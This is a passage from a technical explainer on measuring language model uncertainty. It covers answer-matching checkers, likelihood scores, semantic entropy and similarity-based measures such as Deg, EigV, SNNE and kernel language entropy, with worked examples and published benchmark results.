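Normalising strings won't match 1/2 with 0.5. Math-Verify, an open-source checker from the AI company Hugging Face, first converts each answer into a symbolic expression. According to its documentation, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, its tests include whether the strings match, whether the expressions have the same structure (as a + b and b + a do), whether two numbers agree to a set precision, and whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the string comparison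 first and the symbolic one only if that fails.

Most failures occur when the checker reads the answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* lists answers that an older checker could not extract, including the simple fraction 7/9. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that SymPy, the software library that does the algebra, failed to match −4ni with −4in when the imaginary unit i was also typeset differently.

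When these checkers err, they tend to reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested one from the Qwen project on four datasets. Its precision was 1, meaning essentially every answer it accepted was correct. Its recall was 0.94 or 0.95 on three datasets and 0.86 on the fourth, so it rejected 5% to 14% of correct answers.

That test compared answers with an answer key, but the same failures matter when an analyst compares samples with each other. If five samples give −4ni and five give −4in, failing to match these equivalent forms produces an entropy of 0.69 nats instead of zero.

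When a program matches numbers within a tolerance, the groups can depend on the order in which it compares the answers. With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, 1.000 matches 1.008 and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 doesn't match 1.016. Rounding every number first avoids this problem, though it separates close values that fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

Some researchers use a language model to decide whether two expressions are equal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* uses OpenAI's o3, and Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) propose a model as judge in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*. A model judge handles unusual notation better, but its own decisions may vary.

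### Parse trees for code and function calls

A parse tree represents the structure of a text according to the grammar of its language. It is useful for function calls, which are commands that a language model writes for other software to carry out. For example, these two calls ask for the same forecast:

- forecast(city="Edinburgh", days=3)
- forecast(days=3, city='Edinburgh')

Two function calls can differ as strings even though a parser reduces both to the same function name and the same pairs of argument and value. Comparing the parsed forms removes differences in argument order and quotation marks.

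Two programs can have different parse trees and still do the same thing. For example, the expressions x + x and 2 * x give the same result for any number. Matching trees is therefore more reliable for function calls, where most of the content is in the names and values, than for long programs, which can do the same job in many ways.

### Scores that need no comparison

If token probabilities are available, an analyst can score a single output without comparing it with anything. Analysts commonly combine the negative log-likelihoods of its tokens in one of three ways. In the output "It is Paris.", the three words had probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and every other token had probability 1.

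| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0 + 0 | 1.02 |
| Average | 1.02 / 5 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | Largest single term | 0.69 |

The average here includes the tokens for the full stop and the end marker. Without them it would be 0.34, so a report should state which tokens were included. Some papers give perplexity instead, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) defines as the exponential of the average.

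The sum is −ln p(y | x), the negative log-likelihood of the whole output. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to compute it for the most probable output, y*. Entropy is the expected penalty when a prediction is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the penalty is instead 0 for y* and 1 for any other output, the expected penalty is 1 − p(y*), which ranks prompts in the same order as −ln p(y*). The value of −ln p(y*) never exceeds the entropy over exact strings. In the Scotland example it is 0.92, for "Glasgow", against an entropy of 1.28.

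Finding y* would mean searching every possible text, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy output instead. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If two equally likely texts follow from A, each has probability 0.3. If only one text follows from B, it has probability 0.4, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it chooses A first. In Aichberger and colleagues' tests, a wider search improved the results only slightly.

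Herbold and Lemmerich express this method as an estimation filter that keeps only the top token at each step. Only one text passes this filter, so the rescaling in their formula would always set that text's probability to 1 and the score to zero. An analyst who uses the filter must therefore skip the rescaling.

Aichberger and colleagues compared this greedy likelihood score with five entropy measures that each used ten samples. The greedy score's AUROC averaged 0.72 over six models and three sets of questions, against 0.71 for the best entropy measure. It was ahead in 13 of 18 settings.

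A likelihood score still depends on form, because it applies to one exact wording. If a model always names Edinburgh but spreads its probability evenly over ten phrasings, the score is 2.30, higher than the 0.92 for "Glasgow". Longer answers can be phrased in more ways. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the score's AUROC fell from 0.70 on short phrases to 0.56 on full sentences. The AUROC of the best entropy measure fell less, from 0.71 to 0.60.

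### A test on function calls

Function calls have a strict format and can do damage, for example by transferring money or deleting data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores could identify wrong calls before any software ran them.

Ye and colleagues tested eight open models, with between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters, on a combined set of 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The requests needed one or more function calls, and some included functions that the model had to ignore. For each request, they drew ten samples at temperature 1 and took one greedy output, which they marked by comparing its parse tree with the correct answer. They left out the 3.4% of greedy outputs that no parser could read, since those would never run.

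| Score | Outputs used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy likelihood, meaningful tokens only | 1 | 0.78 |
| Greedy likelihood | 1 | 0.76 |
| Entropy over matching parse trees | 10 | 0.74 |
| Entropy over identical strings | 10 | 0.72 |
| Maximum token negative log-likelihood | 1 | 0.72 |
| Average token negative log-likelihood | 1 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 1 | 0.61 |

Ye and colleagues also tried grouping calls by textual entailment, in which a second model judges whether each text implies the other. They tested this on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it gave an AUROC of 0.60, against 0.75 for grouping identical strings. They attribute the lower score to a mismatch between the method and the task. Two calls are equivalent if they pass the same values to the same function, which is different from one sentence implying another.

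Sampling is less useful here because the format leaves the model few choices. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on open questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups, compared with 6.4 on the open questions.

In one failure, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and added an argument, year=1882, that didn't belong. All ten samples repeated the mistake and differed only in details such as quotation marks, so grouping them by parse tree gave an entropy of zero. But the token "year" had a slightly lower probability than most, which raised the likelihood score. If a model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all contain it 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so sampling often misses uncertainty that the token's probability shows directly.

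The likelihood score also includes the model's uncertainty about quotation marks, which doesn't matter. To remove it, Ye and colleagues kept only the tokens that determine whether the model makes a call, which function it uses, and the names, values and number of the arguments. This raised the mean AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, but the gain was not statistically significant, and the median difference across the eight models was zero.

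Likelihood's advantage over entropy is also modest. Greedy likelihood had the higher median on all ten combinations of tasks tested, but the difference was significant only on the two that included requests no available function could satisfy. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 brought entropy over parse trees up to 0.78 on the combined test, the same as the best likelihood score. Entropy still requires ten samples, so the main advantage of greedy likelihood is that it performs about as well with much less computation.

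It does need token probabilities, which many leading models don't provide. Counting how many of the ten samples fall in each parse-tree group doesn't require them, and the entropy of those counts also reached 0.74.

Even an AUROC in this range is useful. On the hardest of the four basic tasks, refusing to run the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty scores (computed from the meaningful tokens) raised accuracy among the rest from 79% to 86%.

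### When form is the right test

The right rule for comparing answers depends on what will receive the output. Requiring identical strings makes sense when the output goes to software that accepts only one exact form. Atil and colleagues point out that a formatting change that a person would barely notice can break a program that parses a model's response.

The best way to compare multiple-choice answers, numbers and function calls is usually the loosest one that still preserves every difference that matters to the task. This means comparing option letters, numerical values and parse trees, respectively, and checking a sample of the parser's decisions by hand.

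Matching by form inflates the measured uncertainty of answers in ordinary prose, and the inflation grows as the answers get longer. It can also make a model look sensitive to a prompt's wording when rewording the prompt has changed only the format of the answers. Computing entropy before and after extracting the answers shows roughly how large the problem is.

Identical strings can also have different meanings. "Cambridge" might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, but every syntactic rule treats the two as the same answer. Conversely, "the city where the Scottish Parliament meets" correctly answers the question about Scotland's capital, but no rule about form would match it with "Edinburgh".

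## Grouping answers by meaning

An objective function has to compare the meanings of answers to match "the city where the Scottish Parliament meets" with "Edinburgh". Hard clustering puts each answer in exactly one group of equivalent answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy over those groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced this measure, and many later measures modify it.

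### From samples to groups

Kuhn and colleagues define equivalence through textual entailment. One answer entails another if the second follows from the first. "Edinburgh, on the Firth of Forth" entails "Edinburgh", but "Edinburgh" doesn't entail the longer answer, which adds a fact. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to one unchanged prompt, usually ten.
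2. Let the first answer start a group. Test each later answer against the first member of each existing group, in both directions. If it matches, add it to that group, and if it matches none, let it start a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

A small classifier does the testing by labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, a task known as natural language inference. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They put the question before each answer because a bare answer such as "Edinburgh" isn't a statement and so can't entail anything.

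In the running example, "Edinburgh" starts the first group, the two full sentences join it, and "Glasgow" starts a second. This takes three comparisons, or six runs of the classifier. The groups have probabilities 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 and 0.4, so

H = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673 nats

compared with 1.280 nats when only identical strings match. Extracting the last city gave the same 0.673, but that needed a rule written for questions about cities.

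In Herbold and Lemmerich's terms, the objective function returns 1 for two texts in the same group and 0 otherwise. With this function, their formula for adjusted probabilities gives every text the total of its group, so Edinburgh's 0.6 enters three times, once per wording. The resulting entropy is 1.37, which is higher than with no grouping. The formula needs an extra step that counts each group once, which gives the correct entropy of 0.673.

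### With token probabilities and without

An analyst normally has only a sample of the possible texts, so the group totals don't add up to 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, rescale them:

P(C) = Σ p(s | x) over sampled texts s in group C / Σ p(s | x) over all sampled texts

The sums should include each distinct text only once. If an analyst adds a text's probability every time it is sampled, common texts are weighted by both their probability and their frequency. With many samples, the weights in the example would approach 0.3², 0.2², 0.1² and 0.4², which puts Glasgow ahead with 53%.

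This formula replaced an earlier estimate by Kuhn and colleagues, whose printed version averages −ln P(C) over the groups, giving each group equal weight. For two groups with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the earlier estimate gives 0.71 instead of 0.67, even though the probabilities are exact.

Farquhar and colleagues also normalise for length, using the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. This gives long answers more weight. If each word, full stop and end marker is one token, Edinburgh's share in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.76 and the entropy falls to 0.55. They acknowledge that normalising this way has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in some experiments.

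The second version needs no token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy uses the share of samples in each group:

P(C) = number of samples in C / number of samples

Six Edinburghs and four Glasgows give 0.673 again, while seven and three give 0.611. (A later section deals with the errors that come from small samples.)

Whether group probabilities are estimated by counting answers or from token probabilities seems to matter little. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods across five models and four datasets and found that the group probabilities were almost identical on average. Token probabilities mainly helped when the sample happened to include a very rare answer, because they reduced that answer's weight. Counting is therefore a reasonable substitute when a model's token probabilities aren't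 available.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open models from the OPT family, with between 2.7 and 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA, in which the model answers from a supplied paragraph. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the answer key. The results for the largest model were:

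| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average number of groups, correct answers | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of groups, wrong answers | 3.89 | 1.77 |

Grouping answers by meaning improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.03. On CoQA, the gain nearly disappeared when an answer had to match the answer key exactly to count as correct, with semantic entropy scoring 0.675 and entropy over strings 0.673.

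Semantic entropy had a much larger lead in Farquhar and colleagues' study. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and school mathematics. The models answered in full sentences, GPT-3.5 judged entailment, and GPT-4 marked the answers. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations gave 0.687. Full sentences can be worded in more ways than short phrases, which probably explains part of the larger gain.

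Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in some samples and KRAS G12D in others.

### Splitting a long text into claims

Two biographies of the same person rarely have the same meaning as a whole, even if they agree on every fact they share. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because one sample may go on to the person's family and another to their career. Farquhar and colleagues instead tested each claim separately:

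1. A language model splits the text into single factual claims.
2. It writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. For each question, the analyst computes discrete semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

They applied the method to 21 biographies written by GPT-4, containing 150 claims, of which 45 were false. It identified false claims better than two ways of asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true, though one of these did slightly better, only when the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

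The second step was the main source of error because some questions missed the point of the claim. To handle refusals, Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided". The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set. *SeSE* (2025), which used this method as a baseline for long texts, also notes the extra assumptions and the computation needed for sampling.

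### How it ranks in later studies

Semantic entropy has done less well in recent comparisons. McCabe and colleagues compared 11 measures by how well they detected wrong answers from five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Both versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. Entropy over exact strings came third or fourth, ahead of both versions, which is the reverse of the 2024 result.

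EigV, a measure that uses graded similarity instead of groups, was among the top three. EigV and Deg, which also uses graded similarity, were the two best of the 21 methods that Ou and colleagues tested.

Grouping short answers by entailment can be worse than comparing strings. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced normalised exact match with a small entailment model on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement between answers. Short answers have few rewordings to merge, so the entailment model's mistakes probably outweighed its benefits. Ye and colleagues found a much larger loss on function calls.

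These rankings depend on both the entropy formula and the grouping of answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) separates their effects by keeping several existing formulas and replacing only the model that compares answers. The replacement improved results in 120 of 126 settings, and the best combination reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from how existing methods decide which answers match.

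### The right groups depend on the question

Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. A television historian would treat these as the same answer, but someone checking a contract might not.

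Instructions to the comparer can settle such cases, but writing them means choosing how broad the groups should be. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, told GPT-5-mini to group answers that named the same drug or the same class of drug. Under that rule, ibuprofen and naproxen could count as one answer. That may be fine for judging a treatment plan, but it is wrong for filling a prescription. *Calibrated?* acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction.

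### The order of comparison can change the groups

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the entailment test so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this test, "1998" would match both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", even though those two dates contradict each other.

Matching of this kind isn't transitive: A can match B and B can match C even though A doesn't match C. As with numbers matched within a tolerance, the groups then depend on which answer comes first:

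| Order of the three answers | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "1998", "1 October 1998", "3 March 1998" | All three together | 0 |
| "1 October 1998", "1998", "3 March 1998" | First two together, third alone | 0.64 |

The strict test is logically transitive, but a classifier's mistakes can break transitivity. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but found that most cases in their data were clear-cut.

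One remedy is to compare every pair and put all connected answers in one group, as *VISTA* (2026) and *HEDGE* (2025) do for models that read images. The order of the answers then no longer matters, but a single link can join two large groups. In the example, "1998" always puts the two dates in the same group.

A false link can merge groups of answers that mean different things. Suppose a model gives six differently worded answers meaning Edinburgh and four meaning Glasgow, which makes 24 pairs that should not match. If the comparer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each pair, independently of the others, there is a 21% chance of at least one false link. A single false link would merge the two cities into one group and reduce the entropy from 0.67 to zero.

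### Longer answers fall into separate groups

Longer answers can include more extra details, and one extra detail is enough to break entailment in one direction. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of groups they formed. These answers averaged only 4.1 words across five sets of questions, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B.

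If all ten answers end up in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether they are ten wordings of one answer or ten unrelated answers. The version that uses token probabilities still varies, but it is then an entropy over individual texts, which grouping was meant to avoid.

Hoche and colleagues found the same problem with much simpler sentences. They took 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment classifiers gave these pairs an average score of 0.29, where 1 would be a full match. Pairs of a full sentence and the bare name from the answer key averaged 0.27.

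### When the comparer is wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled cases from each dataset. It was right 93% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At temperature 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the paragraph, and the classifier's accuracy dropped to 61% in a check of 100 cases.

Even a 5% error rate matters, because each set of samples needs many comparisons. Suppose all ten samples name Edinburgh in different words, and the classifier wrongly separates 5% of matching pairs. The nine comparisons with the first answer then have a 37% chance of producing at least one false split. One false split raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33. A false merge lowers the entropy, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

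A general language model isn't necessarily a better comparer. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with more than one correct answer, such as naming a continent, and kept 131 of them after a person had checked the list. A person also grouped GPT-4o-mini's 100 answers to each question. McCabe and colleagues then measured how often each comparer agreed with the person about whether two answers belonged together:

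| Comparer | Several meanings present | Only one meaning present |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 80% |

Grouping accuracy can be higher on ordinary factual questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped answers with about 94% accuracy. The most common error was putting wordy refusals into separate groups, which makes a model that consistently declines to answer look uncertain.

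### Other ways to form groups

When a language model compares the answers, it is easy to specify what counts as a match. *VISTA* asks a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whether one answer's core claim covers the other's, and tells it to ignore differences in detail. *Calibrated?* has GPT-5-mini group all the answers in a single prompt. It checked 50 groups to see whether the answers within each were similar. This kind of check can find false merges but not false splits, because finding those requires comparing answers from different groups.

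Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, accepts that the comparer will make mistakes and tries to average them out. Suppose the comparer says "same" with probability p for two texts that share a meaning, and with a lower probability q for two that don't. Liu's method, called semantic spectral entropy, works as follows:

1. Ask about every pair and record the verdicts in a matrix E, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different".
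2. Compute L = D − E, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each text's number of "same" verdicts.
3. Find the K eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, where K is the number of groups. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales.) They give each text K coordinates, and texts with similar verdicts end up close together.
4. Split the texts into K clusters of nearby points and compute the entropy from the cluster sizes.

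Because this approach uses all the verdicts, one false link between an Edinburgh answer and a Glasgow answer matters much less than it does when any single link merges two groups. The other 23 pairs of Edinburgh and Glasgow answers are still judged to differ in meaning.

Liu proves that the entropy of the recovered groups converges to the entropy of the true groups as the number of texts n grows. If the number of groups is fixed and none is too small, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This error comes from mistakes in grouping, and random variation in which answers are sampled adds a separate error.

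The proof treats the comparer's mistakes as random. A comparer that always separates long answers from short ones makes the same mistake at every sample size, so more samples would only make the wrong groups clearer. The method also needs a value for K. Liu suggests cross-validation, which tests how well each candidate value predicts verdicts left out of the calculation, but ten answers provide little data for this. If all ten answers name Edinburgh, setting K to 2 still splits them into two groups and gives an entropy of at least 0.33.

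The methods also differ greatly in cost:

| Way of forming groups | Model runs for 10 answers | Model runs for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment against first members | 18 to 90 | 198 to 9,900 |
| Every pair in both directions, including Liu's method | 90 | 9,900 |
| Encoding each answer separately | 10 | 100 |
| One prompt containing all answers | 1 | 1, if they fit |

The low figures in the first row apply when all answers match, and the high ones when none do. Kuhn and colleagues considered the added computation minor, since one comparison by their small classifier took less time than generating a single token with the main model. It is no longer minor if each comparison is a call to a large language model, because grouping ten answers could then take 90 calls. Merging identical strings first reduces the number of calls.

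Encoding takes less compute because the model processes each answer only once. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar texts should get similar embeddings. General-purpose encoders respond too strongly to topic. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the original and changed versions contradicted each other but still had an average similarity of 0.91. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) joins the question to each answer before encoding it and uses an encoder trained to separate sentences with different meanings.

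Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder, which also takes the question as input along with the answer. They sampled Llama 3.1 8B's answers to NQ-Open questions and had another model mark them as correct or wrong. They used two correct answers to the same question as an example of the same meaning, and a correct and a wrong answer as an example of different meanings. This avoids labelling pairs by hand, but it assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. If a question asks for the name of a continent, "Europe" and "Asia" are both correct, and training on that pair would teach the encoder to treat them as having the same meaning.

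Embeddings give a degree of similarity, so grouping answers with them requires a cutoff. McCabe and colleagues tried several cutoffs with one encoder and compared the resulting groups with those made by a person, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. When the answers had several meanings, a maximum distance of 0.05 between answers scored 0.71, and a maximum of 0.15 scored 0.27.

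## Scoring answers by degree of similarity

Some answers are only partly alike. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. A model might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another. Putting both answers in one group ignores that only Olympia is a city, while separating them treats them as unrelated even though Olympia is in Greece.

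Soft clustering avoids this choice. Its objective function gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. These numbers form the similarity matrix Z, which replaces the groups. The entry Z_ij is the similarity between answers i and j, and every answer has similarity 1 to itself. Exact matching and hard clustering are special cases in which every entry is either 0 or 1.

For the question about Scotland's capital, suppose the three Edinburgh wordings have similarity 1 to each other and 0.3 to "Glasgow". The 0.3 is invented, but some value above zero is reasonable because Edinburgh and Glasgow are both large Scottish cities.

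### One formula for strings, groups and degrees

Ecologists had this problem before language models existed. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their solution starts with the expected similarity between species i and a randomly chosen individual, which they call the species' ordinariness:

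(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

Here p_j is the share of species j, or for a language model the probability of answer j. Similarity-sensitive entropy is then the average surprise, with ordinariness in place of probability inside the logarithm:

H_Z = −Σ_i p_i ln (Zp)_i

With the cities 0.3 similar, each Edinburgh wording has ordinariness 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72, and Glasgow has 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The entropy is −0.6 ln 0.72 − 0.4 ln 0.58 = 0.415 nats. The same formula also reproduces the two earlier results:

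| Objective function | Ordinariness of the Edinburgh wordings | Ordinariness of "Glasgow" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical strings | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.280 |
| Groups by city | 0.60 each | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| Cities 0.3 similar | 0.72 each | 0.58 | 0.415 |

Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, proves that this holds in general. If different answers have zero similarity, the formula gives ordinary entropy. If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, it gives the entropy of the groups. Raising a similarity never raises the score. The drop from 0.673 to 0.415 therefore comes from a more lenient comparison, and the model is no more certain than before.

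The formula also gives a score for a single answer, −ln (Zp)_i, which is 0.33 for Edinburgh and 0.54 for Glasgow. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel, 2024) applies this score to single words to predict how long people take to read them. With similarities based on word embeddings, the score predicted reading times better than ordinary surprisal in two of four datasets.

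Cheng and Vlachos (2024) tested similarity-sensitive entropy on whole outputs in machine translation. In *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, they found that it correlated significantly better with performance in estimating translation quality and recalling named entities.

### Measures on a graph of answers

Lin and colleagues treat each sampled answer as a point in a graph and each similarity as the strength of a link. If the similarity between two answers depends on the direction of comparison, they average the two values. They compute three scores from the resulting matrix W, using only the text of the answers.

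The simplest, Deg, is based on each answer's degree, D_i, which is the sum of its similarities to all m answers, including itself:

Deg = 1 − (Σ_i D_i) / m²

Deg is the average dissimilarity of two randomly chosen answers. If six of ten samples name Edinburgh and four name Glasgow, and the similarity between the cities is again 0.3, each Edinburgh answer has degree 7.2 and each Glasgow answer has degree 5.8, so Deg is 1 − 66.4/100 = 0.336. Dividing an answer's degree by m gives a confidence score for that answer, here 0.72 for Edinburgh and 0.58 for Glasgow, the same as the ordinariness values above.

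EigV is a continuous version of counting groups. It uses the normalised graph Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the degrees. If the graph falls into separate groups with no links between them, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Weak links between groups move some of those zeros slightly upwards. EigV adds up how far each eigenvalue λ_k falls short of 1:

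EigV = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

EigV is exactly 2 for two unrelated cities. If the similarity between them is 0.3, the eigenvalues below 1 are 0 and 0.477, so EigV is 1.52, or about one and a half different answers.

The third score, eccentricity (Ecc), gives each answer k coordinates from the eigenvectors of L, much as Liu's method does. The score is the square root of the sum of the answers' squared distances from their average position. Because the eigenvectors have length 1, it lies between √(k − 1) and √k. With two coordinates, the ten answers about Scotland score 1 whether the split is six to four or nine to one. Scores can differ greatly between questions only if the number of coordinates differs.

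Deg and EigV belong to Leinster and Cobbold's family of measures, in which a parameter q sets how much weight common answers get. Deg is their entropy at q = 2. EigV is their effective number of species at q = 0, Σ p_i / (Zp)_i, provided that W has no negative eigenvalues. The entropy of 0.415 is the case q = 1, and its exponential, 1.51, is also an effective number of answers.

Lin and colleagues tested the scores on 20 answers per question from OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. They rejected the most uncertain questions first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining questions over all rejection rates. These are the percentages for LLaMA 2, with entailment probabilities as similarities:

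| Order of rejection | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.2 | 78.7 | 44.1 |
| Number of groups | 91.4 | 83.7 | 57.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 94.0 | 89.3 | 62.4 |
| Ecc | 93.1 | 90.0 | 63.4 |
| Deg | 93.1 | 90.2 | 63.4 |
| EigV | 93.1 | 90.2 | 63.6 |
| Perfect | 96.5 | 96.9 | 77.6 |

The graph scores clearly beat counting groups, but here they were about level with semantic entropy, which also used token probabilities. The gap was larger for the original LLaMA on TriviaQA, where Deg scored 85.3 and semantic entropy 79.2. Keeping the half of those questions with the lowest Deg raised accuracy from about 62% to about 90%.

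The three scores performed so similarly that the choice between them hardly matters. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity function mattered more.

### Nearest-neighbour entropy

Nguyen and colleagues designed their measure for answers that are long enough to fall into separate groups. For n sampled answers, with f(i, j) as the similarity between answers i and j, it is

SNNE = −(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_j exp(f(i, j)/τ)

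The exponential gives most of the weight to the most similar answers, so each answer is compared mainly with its nearest neighbours. A smaller scale factor τ strengthens this effect. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this makes the measure less sensitive to odd answers than a plain sum of similarities such as Deg.

The raw values look strange. The ten answers about Scotland, with τ = 1, score −3.02. But when f is a similarity with a maximum of 1, a little algebra turns the measure into the formula already used above:

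SNNE = H_Z − 1/τ − ln n, where Z_ij = exp(−(1 − f(i, j))/τ)

The last two terms are the same for every question if τ and the number of samples stay fixed, so they don't affect how the questions rank. Nearest-neighbour entropy is therefore similarity-sensitive entropy with rescaled similarities. At τ = 1, the rescaling turns a similarity of 0.3 into 0.50, which lowers H_Z from 0.415 to 0.279. As τ approaches zero, only exact matches still count as similar, and the measure returns to counting distinct answers.

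A second version gives more likely answers more weight in the outer average. It doesn't weight the inner sum, so it differs from the similarity-sensitive entropy of the model's distribution even when token probabilities are available.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini, with ten answers per question. Both versions had a higher average AUROC across five question-answering datasets than all the existing measures, including semantic entropy and the graph scores. They also came first on two summarisation and two translation datasets, where only Phi-3-mini generated the text. A simple measure of word overlap came second on those four datasets among the methods that need no token probabilities, though it had done much worse on question answering. Word overlap seems to become a better guide to meaning as texts get longer.

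All these outputs were single sentences. For a paragraph, Nguyen and colleagues suggest scoring each sentence separately and combining the results, but they did not test this.

### Kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, use this example to motivate a measure borrowed from quantum physics. They rescale a similarity matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, find its eigenvalues λ_k and compute their entropy, which physicists call von Neumann entropy:

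KLE = −Σ_k λ_k ln λ_k

If six answers are Edinburgh and four are Glasgow, and the cities are given no similarity, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is again 0.673. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix reproduces semantic entropy for any set of groups. If the similarity between the cities is 0.3, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.678 and 0.322, and the entropy is 0.629.

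The eigenvalues can't be negative, because the logarithm of a negative number would make no sense here. Raw similarities from a classifier may break this condition. Suppose "1998" has similarity 0.9 to both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which have zero similarity to each other. That matrix has an eigenvalue of −0.27 before rescaling. Nikitin and colleagues therefore build a valid matrix, called a kernel, in several steps:

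1. Run an entailment classifier on every pair of answers in both directions. Count 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and add the two directions to get a link weight between 0 and 2.
2. Compute L = D − W, the Laplacian without the normalisation that EigV uses.
3. Compute the heat kernel K = e^(−tL). The entry K_ij is the amount of heat that would reach answer j if all of it started at answer i and flowed along the links for a time t.
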